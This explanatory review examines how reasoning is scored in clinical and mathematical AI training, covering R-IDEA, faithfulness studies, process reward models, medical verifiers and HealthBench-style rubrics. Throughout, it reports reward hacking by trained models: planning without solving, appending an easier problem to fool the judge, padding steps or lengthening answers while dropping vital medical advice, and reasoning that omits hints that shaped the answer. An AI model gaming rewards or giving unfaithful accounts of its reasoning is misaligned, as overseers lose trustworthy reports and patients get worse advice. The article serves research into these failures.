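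The correlation is also between models, so it shows that better models tend to write better traces. But a training reward has to identify the better of two traces by the same model on the same case, and Braitsch and colleagues don't report whether R-IDEA can do that. Another weakness is that the highest score, 9.58, went to Claude Opus 4.5, made by the same company as the rater. The researchers checked a sample of 50 ratings themselves but don't report how closely they agreed.

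The scale's clearest failure came in the final stage of the cases. The models had to ask for each piece of information, and how much they obtained correlated closely with their accuracy (0.69). They obtained about 57% of what was available in the first two stages but 26% in the third, where they often missed the genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Yet most models' R-IDEA scores rose slightly in that stage. The scale deducts no points for a test the model never requested, so a model can score well with an excellent summary of the facts it has, two reasons for its diagnosis and two against another. The Dutch doctor who ordered no ECG could have scored 10 in the same way.

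### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Even a complete and accurate account may not describe how its author reached the diagnosis. As Jiang and colleagues point out, R-IDEA and similar tools generally treat what people write as a meaningful account of their reasoning, but that assumption is doubtful for doctors as well as models.

In a small 1992 study, Henny Boshuizen and Henk Schmidt asked people at different levels of training to think aloud about a case. The experts mentioned less of the underlying biology than the advanced students did, although the experts knew it. Boshuizen and Schmidt concluded that experience had condensed the biology into clinical concepts that experts use without working through the details. An expert who writes "volume overload" may be summarising a chain of physiology that a student would spell out.

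Doctors may also find their reasons after their diagnosis. Vicki LeBlanc, Geoffrey Norman and Lee Brooks (2001) showed medical students and residents photographs of patients, together with a suggested diagnosis that was sometimes wrong. The suggestion affected both the diagnosis they gave and the physical signs they reported. A doctor given such a suggestion could sincerely list two supporting signs that they noticed only because they already had the diagnosis in mind, and R-IDEA would award points for both.

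Language models differ because a model that reasons before answering takes its own written steps as input when it produces the answer, so those steps can influence the result. Researchers have tested whether this happens.

In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models, for example, whether one river is longer than another, then asked again with the rivers swapped. Some models answered yes both times, or no both times, and gave a plausible argument for each answer. The arguments can't have decided both answers. GPT-4o mini did this on 13% of question pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it on only 0.04% when it reasoned at length.

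The test behind the second figure detects unfaithful reasoning only when a model contradicts itself, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude's reasoning was almost always faithful. Yanda Chen and colleagues, also in 2025, added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in only 39%.

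A 2026 study by Afolabi and colleagues, which Jiang and colleagues summarise, removed one step at a time from three models' medical reasoning about multiple-choice questions and checked whether the answer changed. Removing a step changed the answer in only about 10% of cases, and improved it about as often as it made it worse.

Some of the other 90% of steps may have been backup evidence rather than decoration. In the second note above, the raised neck veins and the high BNP each support heart failure. Removing either one still leaves the other pointing to that diagnosis, so neither would count as causal, even if the writer relied on both. Removing steps in groups would help to distinguish backup from decoration. The study was also small, and Jiang and colleagues found no equivalent test for the longer free-text answers that R-IDEA scores.

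Faithfulness may not matter much to a reader who only wants to check a diagnosis. Two true facts that favour heart failure are good reasons to believe the diagnosis, however the writer reached it. Faithfulness matters far more when the score is a training reward. Rewarding a step that had no influence on the answer teaches the model to write such steps without changing the process that produced the answer.

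### Claiming less for the score

In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (September 2026), Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo define expressed clinical reasoning as what an observer can see in a model's response to a particular case and prompt. They deliberately interpret a score narrowly, as a judgement about that response and not as direct evidence of how the model reached its answer, of its general competence, or of any benefit to patients.

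Under the rubric, raters score seven areas from 1 to 5, including factual accuracy, diagnostic reasoning, uncertainty and safety. Several of its rules address weaknesses of R-IDEA. The invented white cell count in the heart failure note would lower the score for factual accuracy, because the patient's record has to support each claim about the patient. A model that never asked for an essential test could get at most 2 for seeking information, however many less important questions it asked. Raters flag a dangerous error separately, and high marks elsewhere can't cancel the flag.

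Jiang and colleagues also distinguish efficiency from brevity. Raters mark down repetition and irrelevance, but not an extra sentence that explains an uncertainty or a risk. This is fairer than a limit on length, though raters must decide which sentences were useful.

All of this makes the rubric a lot of work to use. Clinicians have to specify the essential questions, acceptable alternatives and dangerous errors for each case before anyone sees a response, and a rater may then have to give more than 20 separate scores. Jiang and colleagues state in the abstract that nobody has yet tested whether raters agree on the scores or whether the scores are valid. They suggest starting with 10 to 20 cases.

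The rubric still favours a writer who spells everything out. A response scores 5 rather than 4 for the validity of its reasoning only if it makes the link between evidence and conclusion explicit, so an expert's sound but compressed answer would lose a point. That is defensible because the rubric rates expressed reasoning. To test whether the reasoning is also faithful, Jiang and colleagues recommend a separate experiment in which researchers change or remove a piece of evidence and see whether the model's conclusion changes.

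## Process reward models in mathematics

Mathematics should be the easiest subject in which to score reasoning step by step, because anyone who checks a step, such as converting 24,000 micrograms to 24 mg, should reach the same verdict. Two good doctors, by contrast, can explain the same patient's breathlessness differently. Much of the research on process reward models (PRMs) has therefore used mathematics, and it includes good evidence of what happens when a model is trained against step scores.

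In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using school-level problems. They trained one version of a model to imitate full solutions written by people, and another to learn from its own attempts that reached the right answer. The two versions got similar shares of final answers wrong, 22.3% and 23.5%. But when people read the solutions with right answers, they found a mistaken step in 11.4% of the first version's and 19.8% of the second's. These figures are rough, falling to 4.8% and 7.9% if both readers had to agree on a mistake and rising to 18.0% and 31.7% if one reader was enough.

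Uesato and colleagues also trained a scoring model only on whether each solution's final answer was right. Its scores agreed with people's judgements of the steps more often (85%) than with the labels it was trained on (77%), perhaps because checking the steps was easier than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In the Dutch hospital records, most faulty reasoning did not lead to a wrong diagnosis.

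In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI moved to harder competition problems and collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Their PRM picked the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem and was right for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On more than 200 recent exam questions, a PRM choosing among 100 attempts was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. They did not train the problem-solving model against the PRM, so their result shows that step scores are good for choosing between finished solutions, which is less demanding than serving as a training target.

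Since then, researchers have replaced many of the human labels with automatic ones, and several groups have trained models against PRM scores, often with bad results. DeepSeek tried PRMs and then built R1 without them. Most of the progress models make in mathematics now comes from rewards for checked answers, and much of the recent work on PRMs is aimed at making them safe to train on.

### Making a process reward model

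A developer first has to divide solutions into steps, usually by teaching the model to put each step on its own line or inside a pair of tags. The length of a step then depends on where the model puts the breaks, and can range from one multiplication to a whole page.

Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps of each solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step. A neutral step is correct and reasonable but makes no progress, such as stating that an hour has 60 minutes. Early in the project, some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. The researchers still counted these steps as good when they scored solutions. This made almost no difference to their results, but it would matter if a model could gain by padding its solutions with neutral steps.

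People are slow and expensive, and Yang and colleagues point out that they may need a model's help once problems approach expert difficulty. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did without them by defining a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. A model called the completer starts from the step and finishes the solution *N* times. If *c* of these continuations reach the right answer, the step gets one of two labels:

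soft label = *c* ÷ *N*

hard label = 1 if *c* is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

A third method is to have a language model mark the steps as a teacher would. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model mark each solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on each step. The majority verdict matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single marking. If the markings' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 99% of the time. The markings probably share many errors because they all come from the same model.

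The developer then trains the PRM to predict each label from the problem and the steps so far. Given a new solution, the PRM typically scores each step from 0 to 1. The developer can use these scores to pick the best of many attempts, or as rewards when training the model that writes the solutions.

### When a wrong step earns a good label

Labels based on continuations partly measure the outcome. In the drug calculation from the first section, Solution A converts 24,000 micrograms to 2.4 mg instead of 24 mg. Here is how different methods might label that step.

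| Labeller | What happens | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Sees that the conversion is wrong | – | 0 |
| A weak completer, 8 continuations | All 8 carry on from 2.4 mg and set the pump to 0.6 ml per hour | 0 | 0 |
| A strong completer, 8 continuations | 5 correct the slip and reach 6 ml per hour | 0.63 | 1 |

The step is equally wrong in all three rows, but with the strong completer, its label mostly reflects how well that model repairs mistakes. A sound step can also get too low a label. If the problem is so hard that the completer finishes it correctly only one time in five, the step's soft label is about 0.2, well below the label for the incorrect conversion.

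Hard labels become less accurate as more continuations are sampled. If each continuation has a probability *p* of recovering from a wrong step, the chance that the step is labelled good is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *N* is the number of continuations. For *p* = 0.1, that is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with 16. When Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand for comparison, they found that hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more. They attributed the decline to wrong steps being labelled good. Soft labels avoid this problem, but they still measure the chance of success rather than whether the step is sound.

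Labels that partly measure outcome may be no disadvantage if the aim is to pick a right answer. Wang and colleagues found that a PRM trained on their automatic labels picked right answers better than one trained on OpenAI's human labels, although the automatic set was four times as large and its solutions were more like those in the test. Such labels may be less suitable for training a PRM to find mistakes. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the first wrong step in a solution, Rahman and colleagues list a score of 31.5 for a PRM from *Math-Shepherd* and 56.5 for one trained on OpenAI's human labels. The two PRMs started from different base models, so the labels may explain only part of the gap, but labels that partly measure outcome would be expected to produce a gap in this direction.

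One fix is to compare the completer's success rate after a step with its rate before it. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) does this for models that write software tests. If all eight continuations succeed before the faulty conversion and five succeed after it, the rate falls to 63% of its earlier value, and a strict enough threshold would mark the step as bad. When the researchers checked 450 of their labels, they corrected 46, or about 10%. But they were reviewing existing labels, and people are more likely to accept a label they are shown than to choose the same one unprompted.

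When Rahman and colleagues gave the judge model the right answer, the resulting PRM did slightly worse on ProcessBench, scoring 66.4 compared with 67.5. They explain that the judge tended to pass flawed steps when the final answer was right and fail sound ones when it was wrong. The Dutch reviewers, who knew how each patient had fared, may have had the same bias.

Judges also disagree most about reasoning. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models that search for documents before they answer, using step labels from a judge model. The researchers agreed with 84% of the labels they checked. A second, stronger model agreed with the labels almost perfectly on answers (kappa 0.82) and moderately on searches (0.52), but hardly at all on reasoning steps (0.12). The reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample, and the judge had to decide whether a thought added "new useful information", a vaguer question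 than whether a sum is right. Reviewers in the Dutch study likewise agreed more about diagnoses than about faults in reasoning.

### Combining the step scores

To compare whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores into one number. Suppose a PRM gives 0.95 to each sound step of the pump calculation, 0.2 to the wrong last step of Solution B, and 0.99 to a true remark that doesn't advance the solution. Suppose it also gives 0.5 to a bare answer, because there is no working to check.

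| Solution | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, five steps | 4.75 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Correct, twenty smaller steps | 19.00 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Correct, five steps, one of them unusual and scored 0.4 | 4.20 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Solution B, last step wrong | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Solution B plus five idle remarks | 8.95 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
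| A wrong answer with no working | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When positive step scores are added together, padding a solution raises its total. Solution B with its idle remarks sets the pump wrongly but still scores almost twice as much as the correct five-step solution. Averaging the scores limits the gain from padding but doesn't eliminate that gain.

The product is the estimated probability that every step is right, assuming the steps are independent. It slightly penalises padding, but it also penalises careful people who write out small steps. Lightman and colleagues, who used it, acknowledge a slight bias against longer solutions. In the table, the correct twenty-step solution scores lower than a wrong answer with no working.

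When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, adding idle remarks or splitting a sound step in two doesn't change it. But each extra step could receive a low score, so a model can score higher by writing less. A model that shows an unusual but correct step gets 0.40, while one that writes down a wrong number and stops gets 0.50. In the key-feature case about placenta previa, a candidate who left the page blank earned half marks for a similar reason.

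These differences hardly mattered when Lightman and colleagues used their PRM to choose among finished solutions. Ranking solutions by the product of their step scores led to the right answer on 78.2% of problems, and ranking them by the minimum did so on 77.6%, a gap of three problems in 500. The model that wrote those solutions had not been rewarded by the PRM. The choice of rule could matter more when a model is trained on the scores, because it then produces more of whatever the rule favours.

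### What happened in training

Training a model against step scores can improve its accuracy. Wang and colleagues used a PRM to train a small model, Mistral-7B, and raised its accuracy on competition problems from 28.6% to 33.0%. Training with a scorer that had learned from final answers raised it to 31.3%. But the PRM became less useful as the model improved. Before training, using the PRM to pick solutions beat taking the most common answer by 2.2 percentage points, but after training it was 1.2 points worse. The reversal is small, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the PRM was no longer good enough to judge the stronger model.

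Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, describe a more dramatic failure. Many training methods give each step credit for its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The PRM they trained gave negative scores to wrong steps and high scores to the planning at the start of a solution.

| Step | PRM score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | +1.0 | +1.5 | −0.7 |
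| 2. Plan | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| 3. Solve, correctly | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| 4. Solve, with a mistake | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| 5. Continue from the mistake | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

The sum makes planning more likely and every attempt at solving, including the correct third step, less likely. In the experiments, models trained this way learned to plan without solving anything, and training collapsed almost immediately. Each score in the table is reasonable by itself, much like the weights on a patient management problem.

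Rahman and colleagues found three more ways to game the score. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a judge that marked the solution's steps and then gave a verdict on the whole. In the first version, the model learned to follow its failed attempt with an unrelated problem it could solve. The judge marked the second problem and gave full credit. The reward was perfect within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on test problems later fell to nearly zero.

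In another version, the reward for a solution with *k* sound steps out of *n* was

0.4 × *k* ÷ *n* + 0.6 × verdict

where the verdict is 1 if the judge accepts the solution and 0 if not. The model began to split simple sums into many parts. One problem took it 19 steps early in training and 39 later on. For a solution with one wrong step, that raises the reward by only about 0.01. But if every attempt gets the same verdict, Group Relative Policy Optimization magnifies even a difference that small.

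A third reward divided each step's credit by the number of steps. The model then stopped padding its solutions and instead put each whole solution inside a single pair of step tags, so that one favourable mark earned all the credit.

### DeepSeek's reasons for not relying on PRMs

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for setting PRMs aside. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is right, since labels from models may be poor and people can't label enough steps. Third, DeepSeek thinks a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the training process.

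DeepSeek's report gives no figures for its PRM experiments, so readers can't tell how hard the company tried. DeepSeek concedes that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, and adds that its own failures don't prove the approach can't work. The objection that PRMs invite reward hacking also applies to learned scorers that judge only the final answer.

The case against process reward models was persuasive because an alternative worked well. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards only for right answers and the required format, and its accuracy on a 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, the model began to stop, reconsider and try another approach. Some ways of labelling steps don't reward this kind of self-correction. Under the rules that Uesato and colleagues used, everything after the first major mistake counts as incorrect, so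 a model gets no credit for catching its own error. Scoring a solution strictly by its lowest-scoring step has the same effect, because the mistake's low score still counts after the model has corrected it.

### Repairs since 2025

Cheng and colleagues proposed basing credit in training on the minimum step score. In the rule's pure form, every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing, as in the last column of the table above. Planning then no longer gains credit at the expense of solving. Models trained with this rule matched the accuracy of answer-based training in about 30% of the training steps.

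Using the minimum doesn't prevent all reward hacking. In the invented example, a response that stopped after the two planning steps would still have a minimum of +1. Cheng and colleagues also report that some models' responses shrank to one step or none, and they changed how training subtracts the average reward to prevent the one-step responses. Their best model came from adding a small amount (10%) of reward for checked answers. However, long, repetitive responses that the checker marked correct could make training collapse within five updates.

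Combining process and outcome rewards requires choosing how much weight to give each. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares process weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Solution A has a process score of 0.6 and the right answer, and Solution B has a process score of 0.8 and the wrong answer. B wins by 0.72 to 0.64 with a process weight of 0.9, but A wins by 0.80 to 0.40 with a weight of 0.5. The ranking changes at a process weight of five sixths, and there is no reason in either drug dosing or arithmetic for it to change there.

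A developer can avoid choosing a weight by rewarding the process only when the answer is right, as Posterior GRPO does for computer code. But if every attempt at a problem fails, none gets a reward, so the step scores can't help the model improve, even though these are the problems on which a developer most needs to know where the reasoning went wrong.

Better judges may help more. Rahman and colleagues trained one judge to mark steps directly and another to explain each mark before giving it. They also required each solution to contain exactly one answer with nothing after it, which stopped the trick of adding an easier problem. Neither judge was trained on reference answers, although the model that produced their training labels may well have been.

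| Source of the reward | Locating the first mistake (ProcessBench) | Average accuracy of the trained model on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that marks steps directly | 67.5 | 44.1% |
| Judge that explains before marking | 65.7 | 47.4% |
| Checked final answers | – | 43.9% |

Training a model with the judge that explained its marks worked better than training it by checking answers, even though the judge never saw the answers. Some of the six tests have only 30 problems, but the lead also held when the researchers averaged 16 attempts at each problem. Yet this judge was slightly worse than the other judge at finding mistakes in existing solutions, so a benchmark score can be a poor guide to which judge will train the better model.

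The 47.4% also came from a reward that used only the judge's final verdict. The judge checked every step, but the model received one number for the whole solution. Adding the share of sound steps to that number gave the worst results of any formula the researchers tried. Another formula raised average accuracy on three of the tests from 41% to 44% by using the judge's marks to decide which steps to credit or penalise. If the verdict on a solution is worse than average, only the steps marked wrong lose credit, and if it is better than average, only the steps marked right gain any. Solution B would be penalised for its last line and not for the four sound ones. Without a penalty for extra steps, however, the model wrote longer and longer solutions, and the judge missed more of the errors in them.

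All of these solutions were limited to 2,048 tokens (pieces of words), while DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero more than 30,000. A judge that can assess a page of algebra may not be able to assess a long search full of false starts. A better judge would also not solve the problem of faithfulness, because training pressure on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative about how the model reaches its answers.

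*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects to learned judges in general. It argues that developers avoided gaming by checking final answers with a program, and that PRMs reintroduce it at the level of individual steps. The paper proposes that a program also check each step, using rules about what kind of output the step must produce. Persuasive wording can't sway such a program, but the rules may cover very little of what makes a step right. A program that only checked whether the third step of the pump calculation gave a weight in milligrams would accept 2.4 mg as readily as 24 mg.

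## Process rewards and rubrics for medical models

A step in a medical argument can be sound and still lead to the wrong diagnosis. Suppose seven in ten patients with certain findings have heart failure and the other three have pneumonia. A model that writes "heart failure is more likely" is right about all ten. But if a developer labels the step by whether it leads to the recorded diagnosis, as *Math-Shepherd* did in mathematics, the step will tend to get a bad label for the three patients with pneumonia.

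Asking experts to label the step creates a different problem. If six of ten cardiologists would start a drug today and four would wait, a majority label would mark waiting as an error. The developer could use 0.6 and 0.4 as labels instead, but a process reward model trained on them would give the same score to a step that may be wrong and a step on which good doctors differ. Scoring a chain of reasoning by its lowest-scoring step would then penalise any plan that includes a contested decision.

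Developers have mostly avoided these problems by using exam questions with one right answer. FaithMed, MAPLE and Med-TIV, three systems from 2026, do this but evaluate the reasoning in different ways.

### Marks for each stage of evidence-based medicine

In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) based their criteria on evidence-based medicine, which teaches doctors to ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient and assess the result. They trained two small models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, that could search medical texts. At each step, the model writes some reasoning and then either searches or answers.

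The researchers and clinicians began with 26 yes-or-no criteria. A language model marked 300 sample chains against them. An automatic procedure then merged overlapping criteria, rewrote those that rarely applied and removed those that almost every chain met or failed. This left 15 criteria, three for each stage, which a medical expert then edited. Examiners similarly discard questions that everyone gets right. In a training reward, though, an easy criterion may be worth keeping, because a model can stop meeting it once doing so no longer earns credit.

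Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, marks each step on the stages that apply to it. A search, for example, gets marks for acquiring evidence, and a final answer gets marks for assessing the result. The credit for a step is

credit = outcome advantage + 0.05 × process advantage

The outcome advantage compares the final answers of eight attempts at a question, and the process advantage compares steps taken after similar search results. Both are measured in standard deviations from a group's average, as in Group Relative Policy Optimization.

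If four of the eight attempts are right, every step in those four gets +1 and every step in the others gets −1. A step whose reasoning is two standard deviations better than that of competing steps gains only another 0.1, so good reasoning can't make up for a wrong answer. But if all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, the outcome advantage is zero and only the process marks distinguish them. The model can therefore learn from questions it always gets wrong, but on those questions nothing stops it from learning to produce whatever reasoning the judge marks highly, even if that reasoning is bad.

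| Training reward | Average accuracy on seven medical tests, 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Right answers only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Right answers and one process score per attempt | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Right answers and a process score for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from scoring each step separately. A good early search can lose credit for a poor final answer when the whole attempt gets one score. The benefit was smaller when the models had first learned to imitate reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, with step scores adding 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger one over rewarding answers alone. More than half of the larger model's gain over answer-only training came from a single test of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%.

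The models' process marks also rose. For example, the larger model's mark for applying evidence went from 23.3% to 41.4%. These gains are weak evidence of better reasoning, since training rewarded the same criteria. Leaving one stage out of the reward mainly lowered the marks for that stage. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report the effect on marks but not on accuracy, so it is unclear which stages help the model answer correctly.

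Some criteria would be easy to satisfy with the right phrases. One requires the model to visibly correct itself by naming a tempting diagnosis, finding a clue against it and switching to another. A model can therefore earn the mark by inventing a wrong first guess, but not by identifying the right disease immediately. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that models may satisfy the criteria without removing unsupported claims. They did not test for this kind of gaming or check whether different panels of clinicians would give the same marks. They use "faithful" to mean that the reasoning agrees with the evidence, and did not test whether the reasoning produced the answer.

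### Using the worst step to choose an answer

Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, train a model on questions without giving it the answers. The model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, attempts each question many times. An existing medical PRM called Med-PRM, which draws on clinical guidelines and medical literature, scores every step. Each attempt then gets a vote with the weight

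weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(*S* − β)))

where *S* is the attempt's lowest step score, β is the score at which the weight reaches one half, and α controls how sharply it changes. Here are ten invented attempts, with α = 10 and β = 0.5.

| Attempts | Answer | Lowest step score | Weight of each | Combined weight | Reward for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Clot in the lung | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0 |
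| 3 | Pneumonia | 0.8 | 0.95 | 2.86 | 1 |
| 1 | Pneumonia | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |

MAPLE uses process scores to guess the answer, but the reward depends only on whether an attempt's answer matches that guess. In this example, the guess is pneumonia even though most of the ten attempts chose a clot, so the training rewards every attempt that answered pneumonia. The last attempt gets full credit despite having the worst reasoning of the ten.

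Its best results came from using Med-PRM again after training to pick one of the model's attempts. This got 73.0% right on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, compared with 71.4% for Med-PRM without the extra training. Taking the trained model's most common answer instead gave 68.3%, the same as before training. But on another test, MMLU-Med, the accuracy of the most common answer rose from 83.3% to 90.5%.

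The choice of PRM also mattered. With a different medical PRM, the method scored lower on three of four tests than training the model on its own majority answers did. Most of the scores on two of the tests are whole percentages, which suggests those tests had only about 100 questions. If so, many of the differences could be due to chance.

Fan and colleagues did not test for gaming, but they reported a possible sign of it. As the model made more attempts, the accuracy of the highest-scoring attempt levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. They attribute this to noise in the PRM, and a larger pool is indeed more likely to contain a bad reasoning chain that the PRM scores highly. They also did not compare the step scores with the judgements of different clinicians.

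### A verifier that searches the literature

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, built Med-TIV, a verifier that can search research abstracts and medical textbooks repeatedly while it checks a chain. It writes a critique and then gives a single verdict on whether the chain contains an error. The labels come from the dataset behind Med-PRM. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe them as human annotations and use only the label for each whole chain, not the labels for its steps. The training reward is

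reward = correctness of the verdict (0 or 1) × format (0, 0.25 or 1)

The format term falls to 0.25 if the verifier produces more than ten final answers, a guard against runaway output.

This is an outcome reward for the verifier. If it rejects a reasoning chain because of an imaginary drug interaction when the real error is a wrong dose, it still gets full credit. The critique makes the verdict easier for a doctor to check, but training doesn't reward the verifier for finding the right fault. The researchers acknowledge that they did not supervise its searches or how it used the evidence.

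The verifier, Med-TIV, was tested on a 7-billion-parameter model's 32 attempts at each MedQA question. Taking the most common answer gave 66.4% accuracy, which rose to 75.3% when only the reasoning chains that Med-TIV accepted were counted. With a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose only from 75.3% to 76.0%.

In an ablation, reinforcement learning without search raised accuracy from 61.0% to 69.6%, and adding search raised it only to 70.5%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used Med-TIV only to select among finished chains, so their results don't show whether a model trained against it would learn to exploit its errors. They also did not compare its verdicts with those of several clinicians. None of the three systems has evidence from patient outcomes.

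### Finding errors in clinical reasoning

A verifier can improve final answers without being good at finding faulty steps. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well verifiers find such steps. They took chains of reasoning from seven collections of medical questions, some written by experts and others by language models. They then used language models to insert 14 types of error, such as deleting a safety check, reversing cause and effect or ignoring something about the patient. In one example, the altered chain contains an invented blood test result but still identifies the right tumour.

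Eighty-six physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed nearly 15,000 candidate questions. For 1,000 of the questions, a second physician labelled the steps independently, and the two physicians agreed on 84.7% of steps (kappa 0.69). The Dutch reviewers' kappa for faults in reasoning was only 0.28, but the Chinese questions contained planted errors, which are probably easier to agree on than the gaps in a real doctor's notes.

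Language models also affected the labels. Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three models supported it, and discarded 1,600 questions that failed this test. Some of those physicians may have been wrong, but the rule also removes cases where physicians noticed something the models missed. That could make the benchmark too easy for models.

The final benchmark has 6,500 test questions, each with a correct and an altered chain, and 113,910 labelled steps. The main score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising right ones.

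| Verifier | Score | Wrong steps found |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each step | About 49% | 50% |
| Five open-source medical models, average | 54.8% | 35.3% |
| Med-PRM | 56.1% | 83.8% |
| Best mathematics PRM | 62.7% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| PRM trained on the benchmark's own training questions | 86.6% | 75.7% |

The open-source medical models did little better than chance. Med-PRM flagged most of the wrong steps, but its overall score implies that it also flagged more than half of the correct ones. This is a particular problem for MAPLE, where one false alarm can give a whole chain a low score.

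Training on the benchmark helped a great deal, and so did the physicians' review. Without the review, the trained PRM found 6.6 percentage points fewer errors and raised a false alarm on 5.6% of correct chains instead of 2.1%. But even the trained PRM was weak on omissions. It found 97.5% of steps with an altered number, compared with 68.8% of those with a missing safety check and 53.4% of those with a missing prerequisite. Omissions are harder to detect because the error isn't in the text. Detecting a missing ECG, for example, requires medical knowledge that the patient needed one. Adding training examples with missing safety checks raised detection of those errors by 20 points.

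The trained PRM detected errors well but improved accuracy only slightly. Using it to weight the votes of 64 attempts at a question raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points over an ordinary majority vote. Picking the attempt it scored highest did worse than the majority vote in five of six comparisons. The researchers did not train a model against the PRM, so they don't know how easily a model could game it.

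### Rubrics and the physicians who apply them

A rubric judges the finished response, so it can cover advice that has no single right answer. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 conversations with criteria written by physicians. Each criterion carries positive points for something the response should do or negative points for something it should avoid (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). A language model usually decides which criteria the response meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the total positive points available.

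Physicians don't always agree on whether a response meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 34 widely used criteria. Most cases had only two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in physicians' strictness explained just 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%.

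Borgohain and Mariathas compare the remaining 81.8% with case specificity. The comparison is loose because the remainder also includes real differences in quality between responses. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the question was ambiguous or lacked context, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Supplying the missing details might therefore reduce disagreement, although ambiguity and missing context explained only about 3% of it. The analysis compares individual physicians, so it doesn't show whether a second panel would have written the same criteria.

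### What models learn from rubric rewards

Physicians can't write enough rubrics for large-scale training, so several experiments use RubricHub, a collection written by language models. Points for each criterion are usually added together, so a model can make up for missing an important criterion by meeting others. Suppose a parent writes, "My baby has a fever", and the rubric gives one point for each of seven criteria. A response could miss the most important one and still score six out of seven.

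| Criterion | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Triage: asks the baby's age | Yes | Yes |
| Triage: lists warning signs | Yes | Yes |
| Triage: sends a baby under three months for urgent care | Yes | No |
| Home care: explains how to take a temperature | No | Yes |
| Home care: advises frequent feeds | No | Yes |
| Home care: warns against aspirin | No | Yes |
| Home care: gives the right dose of fever medicine | No | No |
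| Usual score | 43% | 71% |
| Score if a group counts only when all its criteria hold | 43% | 0% |

The long response wins under the usual rule without the advice that matters most. A key-feature examination would give marks only for that advice.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on RubricHub's medical criteria. Its score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the shared physician criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Responses became about four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case.

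The researchers could see the incentive before training by editing the original model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as ordinary rewording changed it. Recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test did not lower the reward. Length was only part of the problem. When the researchers halved the length limit, responses became 42% shorter but scored only 27.1 on the physicians' criteria.

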